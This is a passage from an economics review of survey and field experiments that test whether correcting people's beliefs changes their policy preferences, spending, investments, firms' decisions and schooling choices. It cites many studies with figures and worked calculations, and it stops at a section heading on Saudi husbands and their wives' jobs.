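A count like this may understate the effect of information. If the true effect were always 0.10 standard deviations and every study had 700 people per group, only about 46% of the studies would find a significant effect, and the rest would be counted as showing none. If information never had any effect, only about 5% of estimates should be significant, not the observed 37%, unless many null results went unpublished. Some of the decreases are also to be expected, because people who learn that they are relatively rich have a reason to want less redistribution.

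### Immigration

Experiments on immigration have tested facts about both the number of immigrants and the consequences of immigration. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) ran seven survey experiments over 11 years in which they told Americans what share of the population was born abroad. Participants had overestimated the share. The information lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration.

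People who give high estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, possibly because the hostility comes first. Someone who dislikes immigration may guess a high number because the subject worries them. Correcting the number would then leave the dislike unchanged, which could explain this result.

Haaland and Roth's evidence on jobs and wages, described earlier, raised support for low-skilled immigration nearly as much as it changed beliefs about immigration's effects. The evidence came from the Mariel boatlift of 1980, which brought many Cubans to Miami in a few months. The information also affected whether people signed real online petitions on immigration. Signing takes almost no effort, but it is closer to a political act than answering a survey is.

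The contrast suggests that people oppose immigration partly because they worry about jobs, and mostly not because of the size of the immigrant population. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams used different samples and questions. Economists also disagree about Miami. George Borjas later argued that wages had fallen sharply among the city's least educated men. If he is right, the participants changed their minds without becoming better informed.

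### Automation

Researchers have tested both alarming and reassuring information about automation. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in spring 2022. On average, participants estimated a 35% chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years. A random half then saw a figure for their occupation next to their own answer. Some read that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and the rest that it reflected the opinion of people in similar jobs.

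Both descriptions referred to the average answer that workers in each occupation had given to the same question in a 2020 survey. Economists at Oxford had analysed that survey, but the average was not an expert assessment of the risk. Golin and Rauh say they do not aim to defend it as a measure of risk. The experiment can therefore test whether fear of automation changes preferences, but not whether correcting a mistaken belief about the risk does.

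Preferences changed with the gap between the figure and the worker's own answer. A figure 100 points above the worker's answer raised an index of support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations. Most gaps were far smaller, and a 20-point gap would imply an increase of only 0.04. Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their own answer wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher. Workers who received good news did not want less redistribution, although those who received very good news were less supportive of public spending on retraining and income support.

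The largest effect was on universal basic income, a payment to everyone regardless of need. Very bad news raised the amount workers wanted by 77 log points, which would normally mean the amount more than doubled. However, the researchers took the logarithm of the monthly amount plus one dollar, so moving from $0 to $1,000 counts as 691 log points. If 11% of workers made that move and nobody else changed their answer, the average would rise by about 77 log points. The result may show that a minority accepted the idea of a basic income, rather than that most people wanted a much larger one.

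Workers' fears before the experiment went with both their politics and their plans. A worker who saw a 100-point higher risk scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index, and also on an index of plans to retrain, change occupation or join a union. The information changed only the first index. (Within the second, very bad news did raise workers' stated chance of joining a union by 9.3 points, but not their plans to retrain or change occupation.)

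Golin and Rauh relate these outcomes to the gap rather than to revised beliefs, so their results give no direct estimate of pass-through. At an assumed learning rate of 0.25, the pass-through to redistribution would be 0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88, almost the same as the correlation. For plans, the estimate would be close to zero at any learning rate. The correlation may therefore be a fair guide to how fear affects political demands but a bad guide to how it affects workers' plans, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

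Whether the information is personal may matter too. In an experiment by Ladreit (2022), general information about automation changed people's expectations for the economy but not for their own occupation, and it did not change their policy views. In Zhang (2019), information also changed beliefs about automation but had no clear effect on policy preferences.

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment. One group read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, with a study of robots in 17 countries as evidence. Their concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations. Another group read that robots had shifted jobs from less qualified to more qualified workers. Most people already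 believed this, and reading it had little effect.

On average, the reassuring message did not change support for redistribution, poverty relief, unemployment benefits or programmes that help people into work. It also did not change how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize participants chose to give to charity.

The average hides some differences between groups, but these don't match the changes in their concern about unemployment. Participants had said beforehand whether they expected technology to lower or raise the value of human work. Concern fell among the pessimists and the neutral group, but the pessimists did not change their policy views, while the neutral group wanted slightly more government action. The optimists wanted less government action, although their concern had not changed.

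Arntz and colleagues suggest that some neutral participants may have come to see the problem as small enough for policy to solve. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and the groups were too small for precise comparisons. The evidence they showed participants was about industrial robots. It was a reasonable summary of past research in 2019, but not a forecast of generative AI's effect on employment.

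### Support for democracy

People's attachment to political systems, more than their views on taxes, could rest on principle or identity. In *Where the Grass Seems Greener*, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this attachment also depends on beliefs about the economy, using two surveys with 11,377 participants in all during Argentina's 2023 presidential election. Javier Milei, whom many Argentines saw as a right-wing populist, won the election.

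In the first survey, participants watched a video about either populist or military government. They then saw a chart of an invented country's economy under an ordinary democratic president and said how they thought it would have done under the kind of government in the video. Of those asked about right-wing populists, 47% thought the economy would have done better under them. The groups given expert information read that, according to academic research, output would have been 10% lower after 15 years of populism, or 20% lower after 25 years of authoritarian rule.

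The second survey was about Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile. Participants read either a favourable or an unfavourable verdict on its economic record, from academics, a newspaper or social media. The table gives the effect of unfavourable information, with beliefs and support measured in standard deviations.

| Subject | Belief in good economic performance | Support for such government | Intention to vote for Milei |
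|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing populism | −0.16 | −0.15 | −3 points (p = 0.17) |
| Military rule | −0.11 | −0.08 | No clear change (p = 0.69) |
| Pinochet's dictatorship | −0.06 | −0.03 | −1.6 points (p = 0.01) |

In the first row, support fell almost as much as the belief did. In most work on redistribution, preferences respond far less to a change in beliefs. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. Participants reported their economic belief by saying whether they agreed that Argentina would have done better under a right-wing leader "who confronted powerful groups to defend the people". An admirer of such leaders might agree without thinking much about growth. If the message made people like these leaders less, agreement and support would both fall, and two-stage least squares would attribute the whole fall in support to economic beliefs.

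A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation. One group in the second survey read only that the researchers personally thought Pinochet's record was very bad, and its answers did not detectably change.

The effect on voting is less certain. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in economic beliefs would shift the vote for Milei by up to 25.8 percentage points, but the information in that survey moved beliefs by only 0.06 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that a change about 17 times larger would work in the same way. The Pinochet survey also cannot show that people became better informed, because the favourable and unfavourable verdicts contradicted each other.

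An experiment in Türkiye provides stronger evidence on voting because it used official vote counts. *Misperceptions and Demand for Democracy under Authoritarianism* (Acemoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of telling voters, before the May 2023 elections, how far democracy and media freedom had declined and what research has found about their value in dealing with natural disasters and corruption. In an online survey, the information raised the intention to vote for the opposition by 3.7 percentage points. In a field experiment covering 880,000 voters, canvassers took the information door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. This raised the opposition's vote share there by 0.8 percentage points, and the effect was still detectable in local elections ten months later.

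The field effect is smaller partly because it averages over everyone in the neighbourhood, including people who never spoke to a canvasser. Some of the effect may come from ordinary campaigning, because some canvassers belonged to opposition parties and one of the two versions of the message used partisan language.

Survey experiments miss the effects of conversations between neighbours. Egorov and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checks of two of Milei's proposals during the same Argentine election and found that people's influence on their neighbours offset the direct effect of the fact-checks.

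### Why preferences move less than beliefs

A corrected fact may be irrelevant to what a person values. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief, attributes the flat demand for redistribution partly to people's concern with whether the poor deserve help and to a preference for equal opportunities over equal outcomes. Someone with these views can accept that inequality is higher than they thought and still see no reason to tax the rich more. The brief also names racial antagonism as a factor, and cautions that most of the evidence comes from Western countries.

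If so, facts about unfair inequality should have more effect than facts about the size of inequality. *Mind the Income Gaps?* offers some support, finding that information about income gaps between groups, such as women and men, changed preferences for redistribution and that the effects could last.

Blesse and colleagues provide a clearer example of a belief that hardly affected a policy preference. They told some of 3,066 Germans that 63% of estimates show no effect of inequality information on support for redistribution. The share of participants who named "no effect" as the most common result rose from 46% to 63%. Yet their support for government information campaigns about inequality did not change, and neither did their donations to a research group that publishes such information. People who doubted that campaigns work were also less supportive of them, so a researcher without the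 experiment might have expected the information to reduce support. When participants explained why an informed public mattered, about 40% referred to democracy, which can be a reason to support a campaign even if it does not change views on redistribution.

Distrust of government may also limit the effect of information on policy preferences. In a follow-up experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues asked some participants questions that reminded them of things they disliked about government. This lowered their trust and their support for government policies against poverty. The result shows that distrust reduces support, but not that it makes information less effective. To test that, researchers would have to vary both trust and information in the same experiment.

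The experiment by Alesina and colleagues on poor children's chances comes closer, although its average effect on policy views was almost zero. The pessimistic information increased support for redistribution among left-wing participants but not among right-wing participants. Alesina and colleagues suggest this is because people on the right see government as part of the problem. But left and right also differ in what they consider fair, so values could also explain the pattern. The clearest evidence for distrust is still Sapienza and Zingales's finding on the carbon tax, because people said they did not expect the government to return the money.

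People may also accept a fact but reinterpret what it means. This could explain why optimists and neutral participants reacted in opposite ways in the automation experiment, but so could chance differences between small groups. If people regularly reinterpreted facts to suit their politics, information should often drive political groups further apart. Marino and colleagues found little sign of this in their review. Of 403 estimates, 78% showed no significant effect on polarisation, 12% showed an increase and 10% a decrease. These comparisons split samples into smaller groups, so they would miss many modest effects.

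In Türkiye, the information affected likely government voters more than opposition supporters, who had less to learn from it. An earlier door-to-door campaign, which asked people to vote against strengthening the presidency in the country's 2017 constitutional referendum, had instead polarised voters. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that voters saw that campaign as a more direct attack on President Erdoğan.

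## Effects on spending, investment and firms' decisions

People have more reason to act on a corrected belief about the economy than on one about policy, because a household that misjudges inflation or house prices bears the cost itself, while one voter's mistaken view of a tax has almost no effect on the tax. But spending also depends on income, habits and immediate needs, so even a real effect of correcting a belief can be hard to see in the data.

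### Plans after a recession forecast

Roth and Wohlfart surveyed 1,124 Americans in full-time work in the summer of 2017. The median participant put the chance that output would fall in the last quarter of the year at 40%, while the median professional forecaster put it at 15%. One group was then shown an optimistic forecast of 5%, and the other a pessimistic one of 35%. Participants moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the forecast they were shown, so the two groups ended up about 10 percentage points apart, a third of the 30-point gap between the forecasts.

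Participants who came to think a recession was 10 percentage points more likely also thought a rise in national unemployment was 9 points more likely, and put their own risk of unemployment 1.1 points higher. At that rate, someone who went from seeing no risk of a recession to being certain of one would put their own risk 11.3 points higher. The rate of job loss rose by 7 points in the 2007–09 recession, so participants overreacted somewhat. The effect came mainly from people with good reason to worry, such as those who had lost a job before or lived in counties with high unemployment.

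The table shows what happened to plans and behaviour.

| Outcome | Effect of a 10-point higher perceived risk of recession |
|---|---|
| Planned change in spending on food and leisure over four weeks | −0.13 standard deviations |
| Change in reported spending two weeks later | No clear effect |
| Reported purchases of durable goods, such as appliances | No clear effect |
| Reported purchases of shares over two weeks | −5 percentage points |

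Participants changed their spending plans as theory predicts, but their reported spending does not confirm that they carried out those plans. The estimated effect on reported spending had the opposite sign, with a wide margin of error. The follow-up covered a single week, in which one purchase such as a new coat can outweigh cuts in restaurant meals, and only 737 participants returned for it.

The result for shares is surprising because most households rarely change their investments, and it is based on few people. In the follow-up, 54 participants who had seen the optimistic forecast reported buying more shares than they sold, compared with 41 who had seen the pessimistic one. If the groups were of similar size, the raw difference is about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The regression, which adjusts for prior beliefs and personal characteristics, finds a clear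 effect. But only about 13% of participants bought shares, so a change of 5 points seems very large for one forecast.

### Bad news or doubt?

A higher chance of recession makes the outlook worse and usually less certain. Either change could lead people to spend less. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects with a survey of 10,248 households in the six largest euro-area countries.

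In September 2020, they asked participants for the lowest and highest growth rates they thought possible over the next year. They used the two answers to calculate each person's expected growth and uncertainty (the standard deviation), assuming that values near the middle were the most likely. For someone who answered −4% and 6%, expected growth is 1% and uncertainty is (6 + 4) / √24, or about 2 percentage points.

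Some participants then read that professional forecasters expected growth of 5.6% on average. Others read that the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts were 4.8 points apart, and a further group read both statements. A control group read nothing. (The researchers also told some people how much forecasters disagreed about their own country, but this had little effect on beliefs about the euro area, and they left that group out of the spending analysis.)

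The statement about disagreement stressed how uncertain the forecasters were, yet it made participants more certain on average, because most had been even less sure than the forecasters. It hardly changed how much growth they expected. The average forecast changed both beliefs. This difference makes it possible to separate them, using

change in spending = α × change in expected growth + β × change in uncertainty.

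Suppose the statement about disagreement lowers uncertainty by 0.4 points, does not change expected growth and raises spending by 1.2%. Then β, the effect of uncertainty on spending, is −3. Suppose also that the average forecast raises expected growth by 3 points, lowers uncertainty by 0.5 points and raises spending by 1.5%. The fall in uncertainty accounts for the whole 1.5%, so α, the effect of expected growth on spending, is zero.

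Each additional point of uncertainty lowered reported monthly spending by an estimated 3.4% in the first month and 3.1% four months later. The first estimate has a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The information lowered uncertainty by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, which implies that informed households spent 0.5% to 0.8% more than the control group.

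Each additional point of uncertainty also made people 2.7 percentage points less likely to buy a holiday package, though this effect had faded after four months. Spending responded more among people working in sectors the pandemic had hit hard, such as hotels and restaurants. It fell by 14% per point of uncertainty among households that owned shares or investment funds, and hardly at all among other households.

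Coibion and colleagues conclude that expected growth has almost no effect on spending. They write that a rise of one standard deviation (6 points) in expected growth lowers spending by about 0.1%, but their estimate of −0.81% per point implies a fall of nearly 5%. This estimate is only marginally significant, and its sign is odd, since people who expect more growth should not spend less. The better evidence for their conclusion comes from the group that read only about disagreement. Those participants barely changed their growth forecasts, but among those who had started with very high or very low forecasts, spending rose as much as in the groups that saw the average forecast.

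The experiment also shows a real risk of confusing the two beliefs in a passive design. The average forecast greatly reduced people's uncertainty, even though it contained no information about uncertainty.

People do not seem to cut back mainly because they worry about their own pay. Each extra point of uncertainty about the economy raised uncertainty about household income by only 0.23 points, and adjusting for this did not change the effect on spending. Participants may have been thinking of future taxes or the value of their savings, but the researchers did not ask about either.

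### Inflation and scanned purchases

People round their spending and forget some of it, so a record of what they bought is better evidence than their own estimates. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) had such a record for its experiment with eight messages. The participants belonged to a panel run by the market research company Nielsen, whose members scan their shopping at home. The scans cover mainly food and other everyday goods, so the researchers relied on follow-up surveys for cars, houses and other large items.

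Giving participants simple facts, such as the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target, lowered their inflation expectations by 1.0 to 1.2 points on average. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-point increase in expected inflation, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending, as reported | +1.8% (0.7) | +1.0% (0.6) |
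| Monthly spending, as scanned | +0.95% (0.29) | +0.86% (0.34) |
| Food spending, as scanned | +0.57% (0.27) | +0.24% (0.31) |
| Chance of having bought a large item, as reported | −1.5 points (0.3) | −1.7 points (0.4) |

The scanner estimates are more precise than the survey estimates, partly because they include people who never answered a follow-up survey. They are also smaller at three months, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference is not evidence that people exaggerated in the survey.

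The information lowered expected inflation by 1.1 percentage points, which implies about 1% less everyday spending and a 1.6-percentage-point higher chance of buying a large item. A central bank that publicised its low inflation target to encourage shopping would therefore have reduced spending on everyday goods such as groceries.

More than half of the difference in expectations between the informed and control groups had disappeared after three months, and all of it had after six. Yet the estimated effect on scanned spending was nearly as large at six months as at three, which is hard to explain. People may have formed new habits, or the six-month estimate may be too high by chance.

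### Why the same news can raise or lower spending

Economists usually predict that people will buy sooner if they expect higher inflation. Suppose a household has $1,000 in an account that pays 1% interest. If prices rise by 2% over the year, the money will then buy what $990 buys today, and if they rise by 5%, only what $962 buys. A household that expects 5% inflation therefore has more reason to spend now than one that expects 2%.

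But the same household may also expect to become poorer. If it earns $4,000 a month and expects a 2% pay rise whatever happens to prices, inflation of 2% leaves it no worse off. Inflation of 5% reduces its monthly pay to about $3,886 in today's prices, which gives it a reason to spend less.

Many people also treat inflation as a sign of a weak economy. Those who hear that prices will rise faster may start to worry about losing their jobs, and it is easier to put off buying a car than buying food. This explanation fits the opposite signs in the table, although Coibion and colleagues could not test it directly.

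Another possible explanation is that households delayed large purchases to pay for the extra everyday shopping. The evidence for this is mixed. The highest-income third of households increased their everyday spending the most, by 1.4% for each additional percentage point of inflation they expected, and also cut large purchases the most. But women increased their everyday spending more than men did and cut large purchases less. Most of these differences in everyday spending are estimated too imprecisely to rule out chance.

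The estimates combine all these reactions, so they don't measure a fixed response to inflation. A household that attributes rising prices to a booming economy may expect higher pay, while one that attributes them to expensive oil may expect to be worse off, so the two could react to the same figure in opposite ways. People seem to disagree about how inflation relates to the rest of the economy. Roth and Wohlfart found that fear of a recession did not lower expected inflation on average, although many standard models predict that it would. The estimate's large standard error suggests that participants held very different views.

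### Letters to home sellers

Selling a house involves far more money than a week's shopping, and sales appear in public records. For *Betting on the House*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2020) wrote to 57,910 American homeowners whose homes, worth $34 billion in total, were up for sale. An owner who expects prices to rise has less reason to accept today's offer, so optimistic news should delay sales.

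The researchers could not ask so many owners for their priors. Instead, they used the fact that several true figures can describe the same local market. For a two-bedroom home in one Florida postcode, the annual price growth in the letter could be

- 1.2%, the rise over the past year,
- 3.6%, the average over the past two years, or
- 2.6%, 3.5% or 4.1%, the forecasts from three statistical models.

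Four-fifths of the owners received a letter with a randomly chosen growth figure, and the rest received a letter without one. Comparing owners in the same market who saw different figures shows the effect of a more optimistic signal, even if their earlier beliefs are unknown.

A figure one point higher lowered the share of homes sold within 12 weeks by 0.35 percentage points. After 28 weeks, the difference was still 0.30 points. As expected, there was no difference before the letters arrived. The letters carried a university logo and mentioned a research study, but it is unlikely that homeowners would turn down an offer to please a researcher.

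To work out the effect of the belief itself, Bottan and Perez-Truglia needed to know how far the letters had changed owners' expectations. They showed the same information to 1,404 other people in a survey, and found that a figure one point higher raised expected price growth by 0.205 points. They also used postal statistics to allow for letters that owners had not read in time. Their results imply that about 65% of owners had read the letter, which gives

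−0.35 / (0.205 × 0.65) = −2.6 points.

So if owners expected house prices to grow by one point more, about 2.6 points fewer of them would sell within 12 weeks.

The −0.35 estimate is strong evidence because it compares randomly chosen groups and uses public sale records. The −2.6 estimate also assumes that the owners learned as much from the figures as the people in the survey did. Owners who were already selling had probably looked up local prices, so they may have learned less. If their expectations changed by only 0.1 points for each point in the letter, the estimate would be −5.4 instead of −2.6.

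The estimate also comes from owners who were already weighing offers. Withdrawing a home from sale usually costs nothing, so they could act on the letter by waiting. Homeowners who have no plans to move might not react to the same letter at all. The experiment doesn't show whether the owners who waited did better.

### Expected returns and portfolios

In a standard model of investment, the share of wealth that a person puts into stocks is

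expected return above the safe rate / (risk aversion × variance of the return).

If stock returns have a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), an investor with a risk aversion of 4 who expects one more percentage point of return should raise the share of their portfolio in stocks by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points. Giglio and colleagues (2021) linked a survey of clients of the American investment company Vanguard to their accounts, and found that each additional point of expected return was associated with only about 0.7 points more in stocks.

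The link was stronger among people who traded often, paid attention to their accounts and felt confident in their beliefs. Changes in people's expectations did not predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, their beliefs predicted whether they bought or sold, and how much. This suggests that many investors act on their beliefs only when something else prompts them to look at their accounts.

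Giglio and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs, so their estimate of 0.7 could be too high or too low as a measure of pass-through. Optimistic people may own more stocks because they also mind risk less, which would make the estimate too high. Errors in the survey answers would make it too low.

Laudenbach and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with customers of a German online bank, some of whom believed that the stock market tends to recover after a fall. They told a random half of the participants that, historically, past returns had been almost useless for predicting future ones. About four months later, in early 2020, share prices crashed. Account records showed that customers who had believed in recoveries bought less stock during the crash if they had received this information than if they had not.

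The information therefore affected real investments months later, once the crash had given people a reason to act. The experiment can't show whether the true pass-through is above or below 0.7, because it changed beliefs about how markets behave after a fall, not general expectations about returns. Correcting beliefs also did not necessarily improve decisions. Share prices recovered within months, so the customers who ignored the historical evidence and bought during the crash did well.

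In their euro-area survey, Coibion and colleagues avoided the problem of inactive investors by asking people how they would invest an imaginary €10,000. One more percentage point of expected economic growth raised the share they put into stocks by 0.4 points, and one more point of uncertainty lowered the share in investment funds by 2.1 points. These answers show how people would like to invest if they started afresh, which may be very different from what they do with the money they already have.

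### Firms that hear the news every quarter

Firms set prices and hire people, so their expectations may matter more to the economy than those of any single household. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) studies Italian firms that answer a quarterly survey by Italy's central bank. Before asking what inflation firms expect, the bank tells a randomly chosen group the latest inflation rate, but not the rest. Firms usually stay in the same group for years, so the informed firms receive this information repeatedly.

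Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices, used more credit and cut jobs. The job cuts suggest that managers, like many households, saw higher inflation as bad news, perhaps because they expected their costs to rise or their customers to spend less. In the years when the European Central Bank could hardly lower interest rates any further, firms that expected higher inflation raised their prices by more and did not cut jobs, as one would expect if they thought demand for their products would grow.

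Repetition matters because the effect of a single message fades before many firms can act on it. Suppose a message lowers expected inflation by 1.1 percentage points, and 40% of the remaining effect survives each quarter, roughly the share that survived the first three months among the American households. The table compares a single message with one repeated every quarter to restore the full effect.

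| Months after the first message | Difference left after a single message | Difference just before the next quarterly message |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| 6 | 0.18 points | 0.44 points |
| 9 | 0.07 points | 0.44 points |

A firm that reviews its prices and staffing nine months after a single message has almost the same expectations as an uninformed firm. If a given change in expectations affects decisions equally in both designs, the single message would then have only about a sixth of the effect of the repeated one. A researcher could easily conclude that expectations don't matter to firms, when the message's effect on expectations had mostly faded before the firms made their decisions.

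The repeated message also contains a new figure each time, so its effect doesn't weaken as it would if managers read the same forecast twice. It also resembles the way regular news reaches firms. But asking about inflation every quarter may lead managers in the uninformed group to start following it, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

Central banks face the same problem with households. Coibion and colleagues point out that a simple message changed expected inflation by more than one percentage point, whereas the Federal Reserve's first programme of bond purchases, worth $1.7 trillion, lowered interest rates by an estimated 0.34 percentage points. Decisions to borrow or save should depend on the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a change in either should matter. The message therefore seems very powerful, but it reached only people who were taking a survey, and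 its effect on beliefs disappeared within six months. To influence the wider economy, a central bank would have to reach most of the population repeatedly.

### Comparing the effects

Several of these experiments measured whether people bought or sold something, so their results can be expressed in the same units. In the table, pass-through is the percentage-point change in the share of people who act for each one-point change in belief. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

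| Belief and decision | Pass-through | Change in belief | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of recession and buying shares within two weeks | −0.5 | +10 (pessimistic instead of optimistic forecast) | −5 |
| Expected inflation and buying a large item within three months | −1.5 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| Uncertainty about growth and buying a holiday within a month | −2.7 | −0.2 to −0.3 | +0.5 to +0.8 |
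| Expected house-price growth and selling a home within 12 weeks | −2.6 | +0.13 (figure in the letter one point higher) | −0.35 |

The recession forecasts have the lowest pass-through in the table but the largest effect, because they moved beliefs furthest. The significance of a one-point change also differs between rows. An extra point of recession risk is a small change for someone who starts at 40%, while an extra point of uncertainty about growth is about as large as the typical difference between two households. For house prices, the typical difference is about 5 points, which would change the chance of a sale by 14 points at the estimated pass-through.

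The effects do not consistently shrink as the outcomes get closer to real behaviour, although they should if people mainly exaggerated their reactions in surveys. Reported everyday spending did not respond clearly to the recession forecasts, while sale records show a response to a single letter. The sellers already faced a decision, and the letter was about the price of what they were selling. Someone who reads a recession forecast has to work out what it means for their own job and income before they know whether to spend less.

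## Effects on education, training and job decisions

People decide how long to stay in school, what to study and where to work only a few times, with a lot of money at stake. They often know little when they decide, because the pay-off comes years later and depends on wages they can't easily observe. Correcting their misperceptions could therefore matter a great deal, but it may take years to affect their behaviour, and many experiments didn't follow participants after the survey.

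### Returns to schooling in the Dominican Republic

In the Dominican Republic around 2001, at least 80% of young people finished eighth grade, the last compulsory year, but only 25% to 30% finished secondary school. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen tested whether some students left school because they thought staying longer would not pay. Nobody had published figures on earnings by education, so he surveyed 1,500 households to produce a benchmark. Men in their thirties with only primary schooling earned 3,180 pesos a month (about $190), while those who had stopped after secondary school earned 4,479, or 41% more.

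Jensen then asked 2,250 boys in eighth grade what they expected to earn at that age. On average, they expected secondary school to add 329 pesos a month, a quarter of the measured 1,299, and 42% expected it to add nothing. They estimated an even smaller difference for other men, 287 pesos, which suggests that their low expectations weren't due to personal circumstances such as a bad school or likely discrimination. Over 70% said they knew about earnings mainly from people in their own community, and in a poor neighbourhood few of those people have a diploma.

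The benchmark for the return to finishing school is uncertain because men who finish may differ from those who leave. Jensen's more elaborate estimates were close to 41%, while estimates from World Bank data were 20% to 30%. Even a 20% return would be about 640 pesos, nearly twice what the boys expected.

At a random half of the schools, interviewers read the measured earnings aloud to each boy twice. Jensen randomised whole schools because classmates talk. Four to six months later, the perceived gain had risen by 366 pesos more among informed boys than in the control group. Their perceived gain had started 977 pesos below the benchmark, so the learning rate was about 0.37. Most of the change came from boys lowering their estimate of what they would earn without secondary school. This also reduced the wages they expected to give up by studying, which gave them a second reason to stay in school.

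The table shows the effects for all boys and for those in the poorer and better-off halves of households, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect of the information | All | Poorer half | Better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain from secondary school (pesos a month) | +367 (28) | +344 (41) | +386 (41) |
| Returned to school the next year (points) | +4.1 (2.3) | +0.6 (3.4) | +7.2 (3.8) |
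| Finished secondary school (points) | +2.3 (2.0) | −1.0 (2.6) | +5.4 (3.1) |
| Years of schooling after four years | +0.20 (0.08) | +0.04 (0.11) | +0.33 (0.12) |

Boys in the control group completed 1.75 years of school beyond eighth grade, so an extra 0.20 years is an increase of about 11%. Jensen confirmed 91% of the reports in the last survey round with the schools, so the increase is unlikely to come from respondents overstating schooling to please the researchers.

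The poorer boys revised their beliefs almost as much as the others but did not stay in school any longer. Jensen's explanation is that their families could neither afford more schooling nor borrow to pay for it, which would mean that poverty reduced the pass-through but not the learning rate. This is plausible, but the difference between the income groups is less certain than it looks in the table. The two effects on years of schooling differ by 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.16, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 14. Jensen also did not randomise separately within income groups.

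The information was cheap to provide, and every $100 spent on it bought 0.23 additional years of schooling, according to *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. In Madagascar, telling parents about the returns to schooling also improved their children's attendance and performance over the next few months (Nguyen 2008).

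### Choosing a major, and going to university at all

In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2015) asked university students what they expected to earn in each major and how likely they were to choose it, showed them true figures for the population, and asked again. The students revised their beliefs logically. Expected earnings and perceived ability both affected the intended major, but tastes were the dominant factor.

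A simple choice model shows how pay can matter and still change few decisions. For a student choosing between economics and history,

log odds of economics = taste + b × log(expected pay in economics / expected pay in history).

Suppose a student thinks they have a 10% chance of choosing economics, and b is 0.3. If they learn that the ratio of economics to history earnings is twice what they had thought, the odds rise by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23, and the chance rises to only 12%. Balla-Elliott's equal weighting nearly tripled the estimated response of majors to expected earnings, but even if b were 0.9, the chance would rise to only 17%.

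Wiswall and Zafar also calculate that the information made students better off on average. They derive this gain from their model of how students choose majors, not from later careers, and the intended majors are what students said they would choose.

Information about money can also fail to affect enrolment. Bergman, Denning and Manoli (2019) sent emails and letters about tax benefits for college to more than a million current and prospective students in Texas. The messages had no effect on enrolment among final-year school students, people already at college, or earlier applicants who had not enrolled, regardless of the wording. The sample was large enough to detect even a small effect.

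This result is compatible with Jensen's. The Texan students were sent emails about a tax saving, whereas an interviewer told the Dominican boys about a higher wage for the rest of their working lives. The interviewer also repeated the figures, while a student could delete an email unread. Bergman and colleagues tracked enrolment rather than beliefs, so their experiment can't show whether the students missed the message, already knew about the benefits or found them too small to matter.

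Some students may respond to information by changing what they study. Ballarino, Filippin and colleagues, in *The effects of an information campaign beyond university enrolment*, told Italian high school students about the costs and returns of university and followed them into university or work. Women from highly educated families who received the information chose better-paying fields. Many of them would probably have gone to university anyway, so the information could mainly affect their choice of field.

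Information about the returns and costs of university also affects parents' ambitions for their children. In *Does Ignorance of Economic Returns and Costs Explain the Educational Aspiration Gap?*, Lergetporer, Werner and Woessmann found that 74% of German graduates wanted their children to go to university, compared with 36% of people without a degree. Those without a degree were more likely to underestimate the returns and overestimate the costs. Giving people the correct figures raised aspirations but did not close the gap, so ignorance explains at most part of it.

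*The Role of Parental Beliefs and Public Policies in Financing Higher Education* (Agostinelli, Briscese and Topa, 2026) is about how families pay for university. Agostinelli and Briscese had registered a closely related experiment with 1,000 parents in Illinois, *Parental Beliefs, Public Policies, and Human Capital Investment* (2024). They planned to correct parents' beliefs about future college costs and loan interest rates, and to ask how much parents would save at different hypothetical loan rates. Parents only have to imagine these rates, so distrust of the source can't weaken their response. But their answers are still only what they say they would save, and the researchers planned to use a model to estimate the effects of an actual loan policy from them.

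### Pay at other employers

Workers who underestimate what other employers pay may stay in a badly paid job. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked German workers what they would earn if they had to find a new job, and compared the answers with estimates of their actual pay elsewhere. Most workers assumed other employers would pay them about their current wage. Those who could have earned about 10% more elsewhere expected only about 1% more, so the lowest-paid workers tended to be too pessimistic.

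Some of this pessimism may be justified, because a low-paid worker may have weaknesses that the researchers could not observe but a new employer would notice. The experiment reduces this concern. Workers who learned what similar workers earn revised their estimates of their own prospects towards that figure, which they would have had less reason to do if they had already known it.

The information also changed workers' plans to look for another job or negotiate a raise. The researchers calculate that at least 10% of jobs, mostly at low-paying firms, would not be viable at current wages if workers had accurate beliefs. They assume that workers would act on what they learned by quitting or demanding more. The experiment measured only workers' intentions to act, so it provides much better evidence about their beliefs than about what they would do.

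### Saudi husbands and their wives' jobs

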